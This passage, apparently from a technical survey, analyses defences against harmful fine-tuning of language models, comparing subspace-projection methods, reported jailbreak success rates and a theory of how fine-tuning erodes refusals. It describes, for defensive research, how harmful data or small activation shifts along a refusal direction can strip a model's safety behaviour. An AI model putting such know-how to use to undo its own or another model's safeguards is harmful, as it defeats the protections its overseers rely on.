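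This conclusion is too broad because the measurements show only that moving the weights in one direction perpendicular to V, obtained by training on harmful data, quickly makes the model unsafe. In a space with millions of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to V, including the random ones that the earlier work found to be fairly harmless.

The cosines don't support a broader claim either. Yang and colleagues report that random directions had a cosine of about 0.0085 with V, and they treat the smaller value for harmful updates as a sign that V encodes safety. But two independent random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices typically have a cosine of about 0.0002, so their random baseline is hard to interpret. They also computed updates from harmless data but don't report their cosine with V. If it is just as small, the cosine can't distinguish harmful from harmless training.

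The penalty also shares a problem with Safe LoRA. If V is a square matrix of full rank, Ĉ is the identity and the penalty is always zero. If the code instead treats V as one long vector, Ĉ keeps a single direction out of about 16.8 million, and the penalty falls on almost the entire update. AsFT would then work mainly by keeping the update small. This would explain why, in an ablation, penalising the part of the update outside V made the model safer, but penalising the part along V, which would be tiny, had no effect on safety at any strength. An equal penalty on the whole update would show whether V matters, but the paper doesn't test this.

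AsFT nevertheless did well in the original experiments. Across news-classification datasets with 0% to 20% harmful examples, it averaged an unsafe rate of 4.1% and accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 21.5% and 83.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 6.8% and 81.0% for Safe LoRA. On GSM8K with 10% harmful data, AsFT's unsafe rate was 14.4%, four times GuardSpace's.

### Changing the coordinates before freezing

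Kim and colleagues return to freezing, but first rewrite the weights in different coordinates. Their method, WSR-Tune, runs harmful prompts with refusals through the model and computes the eigenvectors of XXᵀ, as in null-space projection. With all the eigenvectors as the columns of U, the rewritten weight matrix is

W̃ = WU.

Each column of W̃ determines how the layer responds to one input direction. WSR-Tune measures how sensitive the loss on refusals is to each entry of W̃, freezes the 10% of entries to which the loss is most sensitive, and trains the rest.

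WSR-Tune is closely related to null-space projection. Freezing every entry in the columns with non-zero eigenvalues would enforce ΔWX = 0 exactly. WSR-Tune freezes only selected entries, which leaves more room for learning but doesn't guarantee that ΔWX = 0.

Kim and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning and AsFT on mathematics problems. Each cell gives accuracy, then the attack success rate averaged over plain harmful requests and three jailbreak methods.

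| Model and training data | Full fine-tuning | AsFT | WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 41.2% / 20.8% | 19.7% / 5.3% | 39.0% / 6.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, GSM8K | 45.9% / 10.0% | 28.4% / 0.9% | 49.6% / 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 12.1% / 9.3% | 5.7% / 3.4% | 13.7% / 5.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 67.3% / 3.6% | 71.6% / 3.7% | 70.8% / 2.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, GSM8K | 69.8% / 5.4% | 36.6% / 4.8% | 70.8% / 5.0% |

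WSR-Tune lost accuracy only on the smaller Llama 2 model. AsFT lost far more on every model except Qwen, possibly because its penalty on the size of the update was too strong. On the 13B model, AsFT and Safe Delta had the same accuracy, 28.43%. Two such different methods would be most likely to match if both had left the model almost untrained. A weaker penalty might have let AsFT learn more.

An ablation on Llama-2-7B-Chat suggests that the new coordinates account for only a small part of WSR-Tune's benefit. Freezing the most important weights in the original coordinates lowered the attack success rate from 20.8% to 9.2%, with an accuracy of 40.4%. Changing the coordinates lowered the attack success rate by another 2.3 points and accuracy by 1.4 points. The effect was larger for the safety-tuned Llama 2 model from the freezing experiment. Changing the coordinates before freezing 10% of that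 model's weights lowered its harmfulness from 34.0 to 14.7.

### SafeAnchor: several tasks in a row

Companies may fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and the damage can accumulate. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) constrains updates in this situation using Fisher information, computed from 500 examples that pair harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers. For each example, the method computes the gradient g of the answer's log-probability with respect to the adapter's parameters, then averages the matrices ggᵀ. The leading eigenvectors of this average are the parameter directions to which the answers are most sensitive. About eight directions per layer covered 90% of the total.

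With these directions as the columns of S, SafeAnchor replaces each gradient g from the new task with

(I − SSᵀ)g.

One method relaxes the projection of weight updates in layers with low Fisher information. After each task, it computes new directions and merges them with the old ones. It also penalises changes in the model's output probabilities on a set of safety examples, and retrains on these examples if the refusal rate falls by more than 5%.

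The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in turn. Their safety score, from 0 to 100, averages the refusal rate with measures of truthfulness and freedom from social bias. SafeGrad, an earlier method, removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with safety.

| Method | Original | After medicine | After law | After code | After finance | After science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
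| LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

After fine-tuning on three subjects, average task performance was 61.4 with SafeAnchor and 62.7 with LoRA. SafeAnchor's safety score was 85.2, but it fell to 80.1 when the safety directions were not updated between subjects. Strict projection alone gave a safety score of 79.6 but lowered task performance to 58.3, so projection provided most of the protection and SafeAnchor's other components recovered most of the lost performance.

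Relaxing the projection raised the safety score from 79.6 to 82.4, even though it let training change the weights along the protected directions again. This suggests that those directions are an imperfect guide to what keeps the model safe.

Projecting gradients is also less reliable than putting a projector inside the layer. The experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step separately. After rescaling, a step can have a component along the protected directions even if the projected gradient has none. GuardSpace avoids this problem because its projector acts on the update itself, no matter how the optimiser changed the adapter.

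### Weight constraints built from activations

Several of these methods restrict weights but get their directions from activations. SC-LoRA does the same. In that method, Luo, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *SC-LoRA*, look for output directions that are strong for the new task but weak for harmful prompts with refusals. They compute

(1 − β)Cov_task − βCov_safety,

where each Cov is the average of hhᵀ over a layer's outputs h, and β sets the priority given to safety. The leading eigenvectors become the adapter's starting output directions. Both adapter matrices remain trainable, so later training can leave this subspace. After training on harmless dialogue summaries, 0.0% of answers to harmful questions received the worst safety score with β = 0.9, compared with 2.4% for LoRA. Summary quality was slightly higher than with LoRA. But 2.4% is only eight of 330 answers, and each result comes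 from one run.

| Method | Source of the directions | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| GuardSpace | Layer inputs on harmful prompts | Blocks the adapter's response to those inputs |
| SaLoRA | Layer outputs on harmful prompts with safe answers | Blocks 32 output directions |
| SC-LoRA | Layer outputs on task data and refusals | Sets the starting directions only |
| WSR-Tune | Layer inputs and loss gradients on refusals | Freezes 10% of the rewritten weights |
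| SafeAnchor | Loss gradients on harmful and harmless prompts | Removes part of each gradient |
| AsFT | Aligned weights minus base weights | Penalises the rest of the update |

GuardSpace's results are therefore weak evidence that safety has recognisable directions in the weights themselves, though they show that activations on harmful prompts can usefully constrain the weights. Of the six methods, only AsFT takes its directions purely from weights, and its results may not depend on those directions. The division between weight and activation methods is also blurred in practice, and some researchers deliberately constrain both in the same model.

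### Measuring safety and capability together

Most of these comparisons come from researchers who developed one of the methods, and the training settings and safety tests differ between comparisons. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* argues that researchers should first choose the settings that give the best results on the new task, as a real user would, and then measure safety.

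The study fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. It varied the adapter's rank and which layers the adapter changed, and tested every model after each of five epochs. The safety test had 1,840 harmful questions from four benchmarks.

They describe SaLoRA and AsFT, but they tested only Safe LoRA among the methods that protect safety, because it edits a finished adapter and so allows a direct comparison. The table shows four of their 16 combinations of model and dataset. Each cell gives accuracy, then the percentage of answers that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged as harmful. Science10k is a set of science questions.

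| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 45.9% / 5.1% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Science10k | 48.1% / 5.1% | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B, GSM8K | 57.7% / 27.0% | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% | 78.1% / 6.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B, Science10k | 23.7% / 6.8% | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% |

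On GSM8K, the most accurate Safe LoRA version of Llama was much safer than LoRA and nearly as accurate, but the safest version lost most of what it had learned. On Science10k, the most accurate Safe LoRA version of each 8B model was less accurate and less safe than LoRA. The last column favors Safe LoRA because the researchers did not report the safest LoRA model for each dataset.

Some apparent safety failures were failures to write coherent answers. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen-3-4B often answered harmful questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard flagged many of these answers as unsafe. The harmfulness rate for this dataset was 48.7% with LoRA and 5.8% with the most accurate Safe LoRA model, but part of that difference is probably because the Safe LoRA model's answers were more coherent. The researchers recommend measuring perplexity alongside safety to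 detect such cases.

Measured safety also depended on the benchmark. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two epochs and then fell, while accuracy kept improving. Even without any special protection, both 8B models were on average about as safe by the fifth epoch as they had been before fine-tuning. SaLoRA's main safety experiment stopped after one epoch, so some of the damage it prevented might have disappeared with further training.

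## Tests of whether safety has its own directions in weight space

Researchers who project weight updates disagree about which part of an update is safe. Safe LoRA and AsFT favour the part that lies along the alignment difference V, whereas SaLoRA and GuardSpace keep only the part outside a subspace built from activations on harmful prompts. Both approaches seem to work. When Zhang and colleagues compared AsFT and GuardSpace on mathematics data mixed with harmful examples, both made the model much safer than LoRA did, and their accuracy differed by only two points.

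*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) describes a third choice, a way to add safety to a model without harming its other abilities. The method computes gradients on small sets of reasoning, coding and truthfulness examples, then removes from each safety update the component that lies in the subspace spanned by those gradients.

These methods don't strictly contradict each other, because they build their subspaces from different things. But they all assume that safety depends on directions that other skills mostly don't depend on. If that assumption is wrong, something else must explain why the methods work.

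### Keeping the part along the alignment difference

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this assumption on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and three sizes of Qwen 2.5. They fine-tuned the aligned version of each model on 20,000 mathematics problems, and separately on 4,000 harmful requests with compliant answers. This gave them a useful update and a harmful update for every model.

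For each weight matrix, they used the top k singular vectors of V as the columns of U and computed the projector P = UUᵀ. The paper calls these right singular vectors, but its formulas use them on the output side. The "parallel" test adds PΔW, the part of the update along V's strongest directions, to the aligned model. The "orthogonal" test adds (I − P)ΔW, the rest of the update. They varied k from 1% to 99% of the available directions.

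They also ran two controls. In one, they chose k of V's singular vectors at random instead of taking the strongest k. In the other, they took the directions from a random matrix.

For both useful and harmful updates, the energy ratio rose linearly with k in all three kinds of subspace, as it would by chance, so neither kind of update favoured V's strongest directions. Yang and colleagues' case for AsFT lacked a comparison with harmless training. In this comparison, mathematics updates were no closer to V's strongest directions than harmful updates were.

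The projected updates had equal energy but different effects. Each cell below gives GSM8K accuracy after mathematics training, then average harmfulness after harmful training, which GPT-4o mini scored from 1 (safest) to 5. The "random" columns use randomly chosen singular vectors of V.

| Model | Aligned | Full update | Top 25% | Random 25% | Top 50% | Random 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% / 2.80 | 36% / 4.07 | 21% / 3.29 | 16% / 3.11 | 25% / 3.51 | 23% / 3.37 |
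| Llama 2 7B | 20% / 1.74 | 30% / 3.41 | 24% / 2.34 | 23% / 1.91 | 26% / 2.61 | 25% / 2.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47% / 1.55 | 61% / 2.09 | 53% / 1.80 | 50% / 1.66 | 55% / 1.92 | 53% / 1.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61% / 1.47 | 72% / 2.16 | 64% / 1.71 | 63% / 1.55 | 65% / 1.81 | 64% / 1.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% / 1.30 | 81% / 2.12 | 74% / 1.56 | 75% / 1.44 | 76% / 1.66 | 74% / 1.53 |

V's top directions usually preserved more of the gain in mathematics than random ones did, and in every row they also preserved more of the harm. This counts against the idea that the part of an update along V is the safe part. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that V's top directions are those in which weight changes have large effects on behaviour of any kind.

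They describe the effect as equal for useful and harmful updates, but the figures for Llama 2 look uneven. With half the directions, the top ones preserved 60% of the accuracy gain and random ones preserved 50%. The top ones preserved 52% of the increase in harmfulness, and random ones preserved 21%. This could mean that V's top directions matter more for safety than for mathematics.

However, the control figures for Llama 2 may contain an error. At the three lowest ranks, all six harmfulness scores for the controls are identical to those in a separate experiment with mixed data, even though the two fully fine-tuned models scored 3.41 and 3.08. If someone copied the scores by mistake, the controls would look safer than they were. Llama 3.2 1B has no such repeated figures. In that model, the top half preserved 9 percentage points more of the accuracy gain than the random half and 11 points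 more of the harm, so the two differences were nearly equal.

Ponkshe and colleagues also checked some simpler explanations on the two smaller Qwen models. Projection hardly changed general knowledge scores, and the models refused only 3–6% of harmless requests, so projection wasn't breaking the models or making them refuse everything. Projecting one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen model didn't separate safety from mathematics either.

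V reflects instruction training as well as safety training, so they repeated the tests on both Llama models with a subspace from safety training alone. They computed it from the weight change produced by training the base models on safe answers. The results were similar, but the trained models were not very safe, with harmfulness scores of 3.41 and 3.54, compared with 4.13 and 4.27 for the base models. The weight change may therefore have contained little related to safety. A version of Llama 3.2 1B trained on pairs of better and worse answers also gave similar results.

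### Removing directions from a mixed update

A company is more likely to face a dataset that is mostly useful but partly harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update along V's top directions. They report that harmfulness and accuracy fell together, whereas harmfulness should have fallen faster if the harm lay mainly in those directions. Removing V's top directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

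The tables for this experiment are hard to interpret. Their captions describe the parallel test. The scores also rise with the listed fraction, but according to the text they fall as more directions are removed, so the fraction seems to be the share of directions kept.

On that reading, keeping half the directions gave Llama 2 an accuracy of 25–26% and a harmfulness score of 2.09–2.15 for every kind of subspace tested. The aligned model scored 20% and 1.74, and the full update raised these to 30% and 3.08. So even a random half of the update preserved at least half of the accuracy gain but less than a third of the increase in harmfulness.

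This helps explain how opposite projections can both succeed. Each deletes part of the update, which moves the model back towards its safe starting point, and in Llama 2 this reduces the harm faster than the new skill. Safe LoRA, AsFT, SaLoRA and GuardSpace all tested Llama 2. The trade-off was less clearly favourable in Llama 3.2 1B, where random halves preserved 38% of the accuracy gain and 29–49% of the harm.

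Deletion alone is unlikely to explain GuardSpace's results, because its projector barely reduced accuracy. Experiments with V's directions don't test GuardSpace, since it doesn't use V.

The editing procedure may itself have lowered the harmfulness score. Even with 99% of the directions kept, Llama 2 scored 2.74–2.79 instead of 3.08. Removing 1% of the directions should not matter that much, especially when they are random. Rounding is one possible cause, because the researchers stored the weights at low precision and small changes can disappear when added back.

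### Comparing updates with each other

Safety could still depend on directions other than the strongest ones in V. Ponkshe and colleagues reasoned that alignment and harmful fine-tuning would both have to change any such safety subspace, in opposite ways, while mathematics training would leave it mostly unchanged. The alignment and harmful updates should therefore share the most directions.

They measured this with mode subspace overlap (MSO). For each of two updates, they took the smallest number of top output directions that held a chosen share η of its energy. If these directions are the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, and there are k₁ and k₂ of them, then

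MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖_F² / min(k₁, k₂).

The result is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller lies within the larger. For random subspaces in d dimensions, the expected value is max(k₁, k₂)/d. For example, random subspaces of 100 and 400 dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected value of about 0.10.

Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. In the main comparison, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. The alignment and harmful updates were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any model. With the safety-trained models, the useful and safety updates overlapped most. Ponkshe and colleagues take this as evidence that training uses a general learning subspace regardless of the task.

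This can be true even though the energy results were at chance, if the updates share only their few strongest directions and these hold little of the total energy.

The training setup may also explain some of the overlap. The useful and harmful updates started from the same aligned weights and used the same short training procedure, whereas the alignment difference came from a company's much longer process. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, even independently trained networks end up with similar dominant subspaces because they share an architecture and data statistics. However, a shared starting point can't explain the result for the safety-trained models, because the safety update started from the base model and the useful update started from the aligned weights.

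Evidence from gradients also suggests that useful and harmful learning are related. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) reports that when Llama 2 was trained on Alpaca, its loss on harmful examples also fell, meaning it got better at predicting harmful answers even though it saw none in training.

MSO ignores sign, so it can't be used to distinguish an update that strengthens safety from one that reverses it. Ponkshe and colleagues used −V to represent a harmful change, since subtracting V turns the aligned model back into the base model. But V and −V have the same singular directions, so they overlap equally with every other update.

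### Comparing updates with the original weights

Mou, Zhou and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They trained already aligned models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers to make them refuse more reliably. For Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA training lowered the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 18.3% to 0.45%, while the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 54.5 to 53.5. Full fine-tuning on the same data lowered the success rate to 0.05%, but the MMLU score fell to 9.3. The fully fine-tuned models also often refused harmless requests.

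To explain the difference, they compared each safety update with the weights it modified. They took the top eight input directions of the update and of the original matrix, multiplied the two sets together, and recorded the largest entry. A value near 0 means the directions are almost perpendicular. The value was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They concluded that LoRA puts safety in a subspace of its own, where it doesn't interfere with existing abilities.

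Both findings can hold at once because Ponkshe and colleagues compared updates with other updates, whereas Mou and colleagues compared updates with the original weights. For example, if the original weights mainly use the direction (1, 0, 0), and a safety update and a mathematics update both use (0, 1, 0), the safety update is perpendicular to the original weights but has the same direction as the mathematics update. Ponkshe and colleagues also examined output directions, and Mou and colleagues examined input directions.

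The low similarity for LoRA is also less remarkable than it seems, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016. If eight random directions were compared with eight others for every matrix in a model this size, the largest similarity overall would be roughly 0.06. A similarity just below 0.1 therefore suggests that LoRA's updates were largely unrelated to the original model's main directions, not that they were systematically steered away from them.

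Mou and colleagues found some evidence that safety is unusual. LoRA adapters trained on 4,000 finance or coding examples were more similar to the original weights than the safety adapter was, and they damaged general performance more. But the researchers used only one dataset for each subject. The similarity also depends on how many directions they compare. For LoRA, it was close to zero up to the adapter's rank and rose substantially beyond it, because the extra directions play no part in the update.

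### Overlapping activations can still be separable

Ponkshe and colleagues also applied MSO to activations. They ran 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the aligned model and the versions fine-tuned on mathematics and on mixed data. For each model, they recorded the activations at the last generated token. If harmful prompts used a distinct subspace, the two harmful sets should have overlapped more with each other than with the mathematics prompts. They did not always do so, and the researchers again found no evidence of a distinct safety subspace. Further tests on Qwen models with earlier tokens and different harmless prompts gave the same result.

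But MSO compares the directions in which activations are largest, and these need not be the directions that distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose that the activations have two dimensions:

| Prompts | Activations | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (10, 1) and (−10, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Harmless | (10, −1) and (−10, −1) | (0, −1) |

In both sets, the first coordinate holds 99% of the energy. Both dominant subspaces are therefore the same line at η = 0.9 and the whole plane at η = 1, so MSO is 1 in either case. Yet the second coordinate separates the two sets perfectly. Adding (0, −2) to the harmful activations would make them identical to the harmless ones, so a small change in this direction could remove refusals.

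The weight tests can similarly miss directions that matter for safety. If V = diag(10, 1) and safety depends only on the second output, the top direction holds 99% of V's energy but doesn't affect safety.

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) also had to account for this problem. It studies guard models, which classify prompts as safe or unsafe, and builds a safety subspace by singular value decomposition. The method first multiplies the difference between harmful and harmless activations by five so that the top singular vectors capture it.

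Comparing averages avoids the problem and does find differences. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) reports the distance between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts, adjusted for the overall scale of the activations. At its peak, this distance was 0.81 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.67 in Qwen3.5-4B and 0.60 in Gemma-4-E2B. The peaks came 61–72% of the way through the models, which overlaps the 65–90% range that Ponkshe and colleagues averaged over in their main activation test.

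Such differences can also control behaviour, as Arditi and colleagues showed by removing a single refusal direction. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied how safety training shifted activations in Llama 3 8B. They found one dominant direction that governs refusal and several smaller ones for features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories.

Ponkshe and colleagues reply that their results are compatible with this work. They argue that a refusal direction shows researchers can control one version of a model at a particular layer, but not that safety has its own stable subspace that survives fine-tuning and can be edited without affecting other abilities. That distinction is reasonable, but their tests don't support their further conclusion that safety is not linearly separable. In the two-dimensional example, the prompts are linearly separable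 even though MSO is 1.

A direction that works in activations may also be of little use in weights. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a subspace from activations during training prevented emergent misalignment, but removing it from the weight gradients made no difference.

### Later evidence for and against a safety subspace

No other group appears to have repeated this study's full set of experiments, but several papers from 2026 are relevant to its conclusion. Li and colleagues, who found that different safety datasets identify different weights, call the study the work most closely related to their own. They argue that, given both studies' results, a separable safety subspace is unlikely to exist.

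They also show that a method can appear to find a stable set of weights just because the datasets are similar. In one Llama model, they identified safety neurons with each of ten datasets in turn, excluded those that also served general ability, and measured how many neurons all the datasets had in common. Nine of the datasets came from the same source. Adding one of these nine last reduced the overlap by only 3.3%, while adding the dataset from a different source last reduced it by 23.7%.

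Harmful fine-tuning also seems to work along many different directions. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained rank-one adapters with random, fixed input directions, and harmful fine-tuning succeeded every time. Training could still adjust the output direction, so this is stronger evidence against defences that block a few input directions than against defences that block output directions.

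The best evidence on the other side comes from *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), which repaired fine-tuned models by training them for ten epochs on a single harmful request paired with a refusal. An algorithm had selected this example from 256 candidates. In Llama 3 8B, which had been fine-tuned on mathematics problems mixed with 100 harmful examples, the repair cut the attack success rate from 93.6% to 0.0% and left accuracy at 84.7%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 96.4% to 10.0%, slightly below its original 12.1%, and accuracy fell by 0.1 points.

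They attribute this to the safety gradient, which has only a few important directions that point nearly opposite to those of harmful gradients. If safety and mathematics were completely entangled, the repair should have damaged the new skill. But the safety gradient's low rank is weak evidence for a general safety subspace. Each token in a training example adds at most one direction to a weight matrix's gradient, so any short example gives a low-rank gradient, whatever its subject. The opposite signs of the safety and harmful gradients are more informative, and MSO could not have detected them.

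A safety subspace might also exist but be hard to find with these tools. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which each activation combines a few concepts from a much larger set. It proves that looking for the safety subspace directly in the activations leaves an error that cannot be eliminated. First separating the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few learned features, can make the error arbitrarily small. The result applies to real activations only if they have this structure, but it shows how a linear search could fail even when a linear safety subspace exists.

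## A theory of why updates drift into safety-sensitive directions

Most of the methods described so far search for a safety subspace by looking for large changes in weights or activations. But a small weight change can matter more than a large one if refusals are very sensitive to it, so Springer and colleagues define their subspace by sensitivity. They argue that fine-tuning can start in a direction that does not affect refusals and then curve into one that damages them, with the damage growing as the fourth power of training time. They conclude that projection defences are fundamentally insufficient, but their mathematics supports only a weaker conclusion. No published experiment appears to have tested the fourth-power law.

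### Fisher information and the sensitive subspace

Let θ be the list of all the model's weights and π(y|x) the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. The Fisher information matrix is

F = average of ∇log π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x)ᵀ,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The average covers safety-related prompts and the answers that the model itself would generate. For a direction v of length one, vᵀFv is the average squared rate at which the answers' log-probabilities change as the weights move along v.

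Springer and colleagues measure safety as the average log-probability of ideal answers, such as refusals of harmful requests. The damage D is the fall in this average. If the aligned model already gives every answer its ideal probability, any small weight change Δθ does damage of about

D ≈ ½ΔθᵀFΔθ.

If F = diag(100, 0.01), a step of 0.1 causes damage of 0.5 along the first direction but only 0.00005 along the second. The sensitive subspace is spanned by the k eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues, and P is the projector onto it.

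Some independent evidence suggests that damage grows as the square of the distance moved. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* measured how a behavioural loss grew as the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct moved along directions taken from misaligned models. The loss grew as distance to the power 2.001 along these directions and 2.002 along random ones. The curvature was about seven times as high along the misalignment directions, and a few of those directions accounted for most of that curvature.

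Springer and colleagues also connect this subspace to activations. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and outputs, and its outputs on safety prompts lie in a 10-dimensional subspace. If the error signals that training sends back to the layer lie in the same subspace, the layer's Fisher matrix has a rank of at most 10 × 4,096 = 40,960, out of a possible 16.8 million. The condition on the error signals is strong, but the result gives a reason to expect low-dimensional structure in activations to appear in weights too.

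### Why a random update should do little damage

By chance, a random update to n weights would have only k/n of its energy in the sensitive subspace, or one part in three million for 1,000 directions among three billion weights. The expected damage from a random step of length η is

η² × (sum of F's eigenvalues) / 2n,

so the few large eigenvalues are averaged over billions of directions. Wei and colleagues' pruning results are one reason to think that the sensitive subspace is small, and yet ordinary fine-tuning often damages refusals. Springer and colleagues explain this by pointing out that real updates are not random and that F changes during training.

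The first training step already overlaps far more with a misalignment-related direction than a random step does. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* measured overlap with the weight direction that most increases a model's preference for misaligned answers. The cosine with that direction was 0.0000029 for a random step, but 0.019 for a first step on insecure code and 0.023 for one on harmless chat, which is several thousand times higher. This direction isn't the Fisher subspace, and a cosine of 0.02 represents only 0.04% of the step's squared length. But the measurement shows that the number of dimensions alone poorly predicts how much a real update will overlap with a sensitive direction.

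### Three conditions and the fourth-power law

Let g now be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H the matrix of its second derivatives, both at the start of training. Springer and colleagues say that a model meets the alignment instability condition if three things are true:

- Low-rank sensitivity: the k largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
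- Initial orthogonality: the gradient hardly points into the sensitive subspace, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- Curvature coupling: ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

The vector Hg describes how the gradient changes as training proceeds. Gradient descent moves the weights along −g, so after a short time t the gradient is about g − tHg. If Hg has a component in the sensitive subspace, training starts to push the weights into that subspace even though the original gradient did not. The factor F^½ weights this push by how sensitive the model is to it.

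The growth rate follows from treating training as continuous, with dθ/dt = −g. Differentiating once more gives d²θ/dt² = Hg, so early in training

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg.

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive subspace. The second has one, so the sensitive movement grows as t², and because damage grows as the square of this movement,

D ≈ ½(γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8.

Springer and colleagues state a lower bound proportional to λγ²t⁴. But γ already includes the sensitivity through F^½, and their proof ends with γ²t⁴, without the factor of λ.

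A model with two weights, x and y, shows the mechanism. Suppose that the fine-tuning loss is

L = −x − cxy,

and that safety depends only on y, with D = ½λy². At the starting point (0, 0), the gradient is (−1, 0), so training changes only x. But once x has grown, increasing y also lowers the loss. The weights follow dx/dt = 1 + cy and dy/dt = cx, which gives x ≈ t, y ≈ ct²/2 and D ≈ λc²t⁴/8. The table gives exact values for c = 1 and λ = 100.

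| Training time | y | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 0.0201 | 0.0201 |
| 0.4 | 0.0811 | 0.329 |

Each doubling of the time multiplies the damage by about 16.

Springer and colleagues say that the law explains why safety seems to fail suddenly. However, fourth-power growth is very slow at first, so the law predicts little damage early on, followed by rapid decline. If the gradient had instead pushed y directly at a rate of 1, the damage at time 0.1 would have been 0.5, or 400 times as much as under the law. A sudden failure is also weak evidence for any particular power, because a slight increase in the probability of compliance can switch a model from refusing to complying, even if the underlying probabilities change smoothly.

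### What the derivation assumes

Damage grows as the fourth power of time only within a limited window. If the initial gradient has a small component ε along y, then y ≈ εt + ct²/2, and the first term is larger until t = 2ε/c. With ε = 0.02 and c = 1, doubling the time from 0.01 to 0.02 multiplies the damage by only 5.8, and doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies it by 11.8, whereas a fourth power would give 16. Later in training, the terms the derivation leaves out become important, so the derivation can't predict what happens over several epochs, when harmfulness sometimes falls again.

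The theory also assumes that the aligned model is already optimal for safety, but real models are not, and some comply with many harmful requests even before fine-tuning. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues replace this assumption with a weaker one, that every small weight change does damage of at least ½ΔθᵀFΔθ minus a cubic error. The weaker assumption still rules out any small change that makes the model appreciably safer. If such a change exists, fine-tuning could raise or lower safety in direct proportion to time, and early in training this effect would outweigh one that grows as t⁴.

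The derivation also describes plain gradient descent with tiny steps, where t is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. Optimisers such as AdamW follow a different path. D measures the probability of particular ideal answers, so a model that started refusing in different words would count as damaged.

### Does projection have to fail?

Springer and colleagues argue that projections offer only temporary protection because curvature moves training back into the sensitive subspace. In the two-weight example, whether this happens depends on how the projection is applied. Checking only the first gradient would reveal no problem, because that gradient has no component along y, and training would then do the damage shown in the table. But if the defence removes the y component from every gradient, y stays at zero and there is no damage, however large c is. The same is true in any number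 of dimensions, because the sum of steps with no component in a fixed subspace also has no component in it.

For repeated projection to fail, the sensitive subspace itself has to rotate as the weights change. A modified example shows what happens then. Let the damage be

D = ½λ(y − cx²/2)².

At the start, the sensitive direction is still y, and all three conditions hold with the same values. But the safe settings now lie on the curve y = cx²/2, so the sensitive direction turns as x grows.

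| Sensitive direction | Damage with ordinary training | Damage when every gradient's y component is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | λc²t⁴/8 | 0 |
| Rotating | about λc⁶t⁸/128 | λc²t⁴/8 |

When the sensitive direction rotates, the projection fails, and the damage grows as the fourth power of time. Ordinary training is much safer in this case because it happens to follow the safe curve closely. A defence that recalculated the sensitive direction at every step would also follow the curve and avoid the damage.

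The three conditions also don't guarantee the fourth-power law. In the example, ordinary training meets all three, but the damage grows only as t⁸. The published proof doesn't cover this case because it subtracts an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ early in training. Another appendix covers rotation, but its result requires the curvature coupling to be stronger than the rotation, and the main text describes rotation as only a minor correction.

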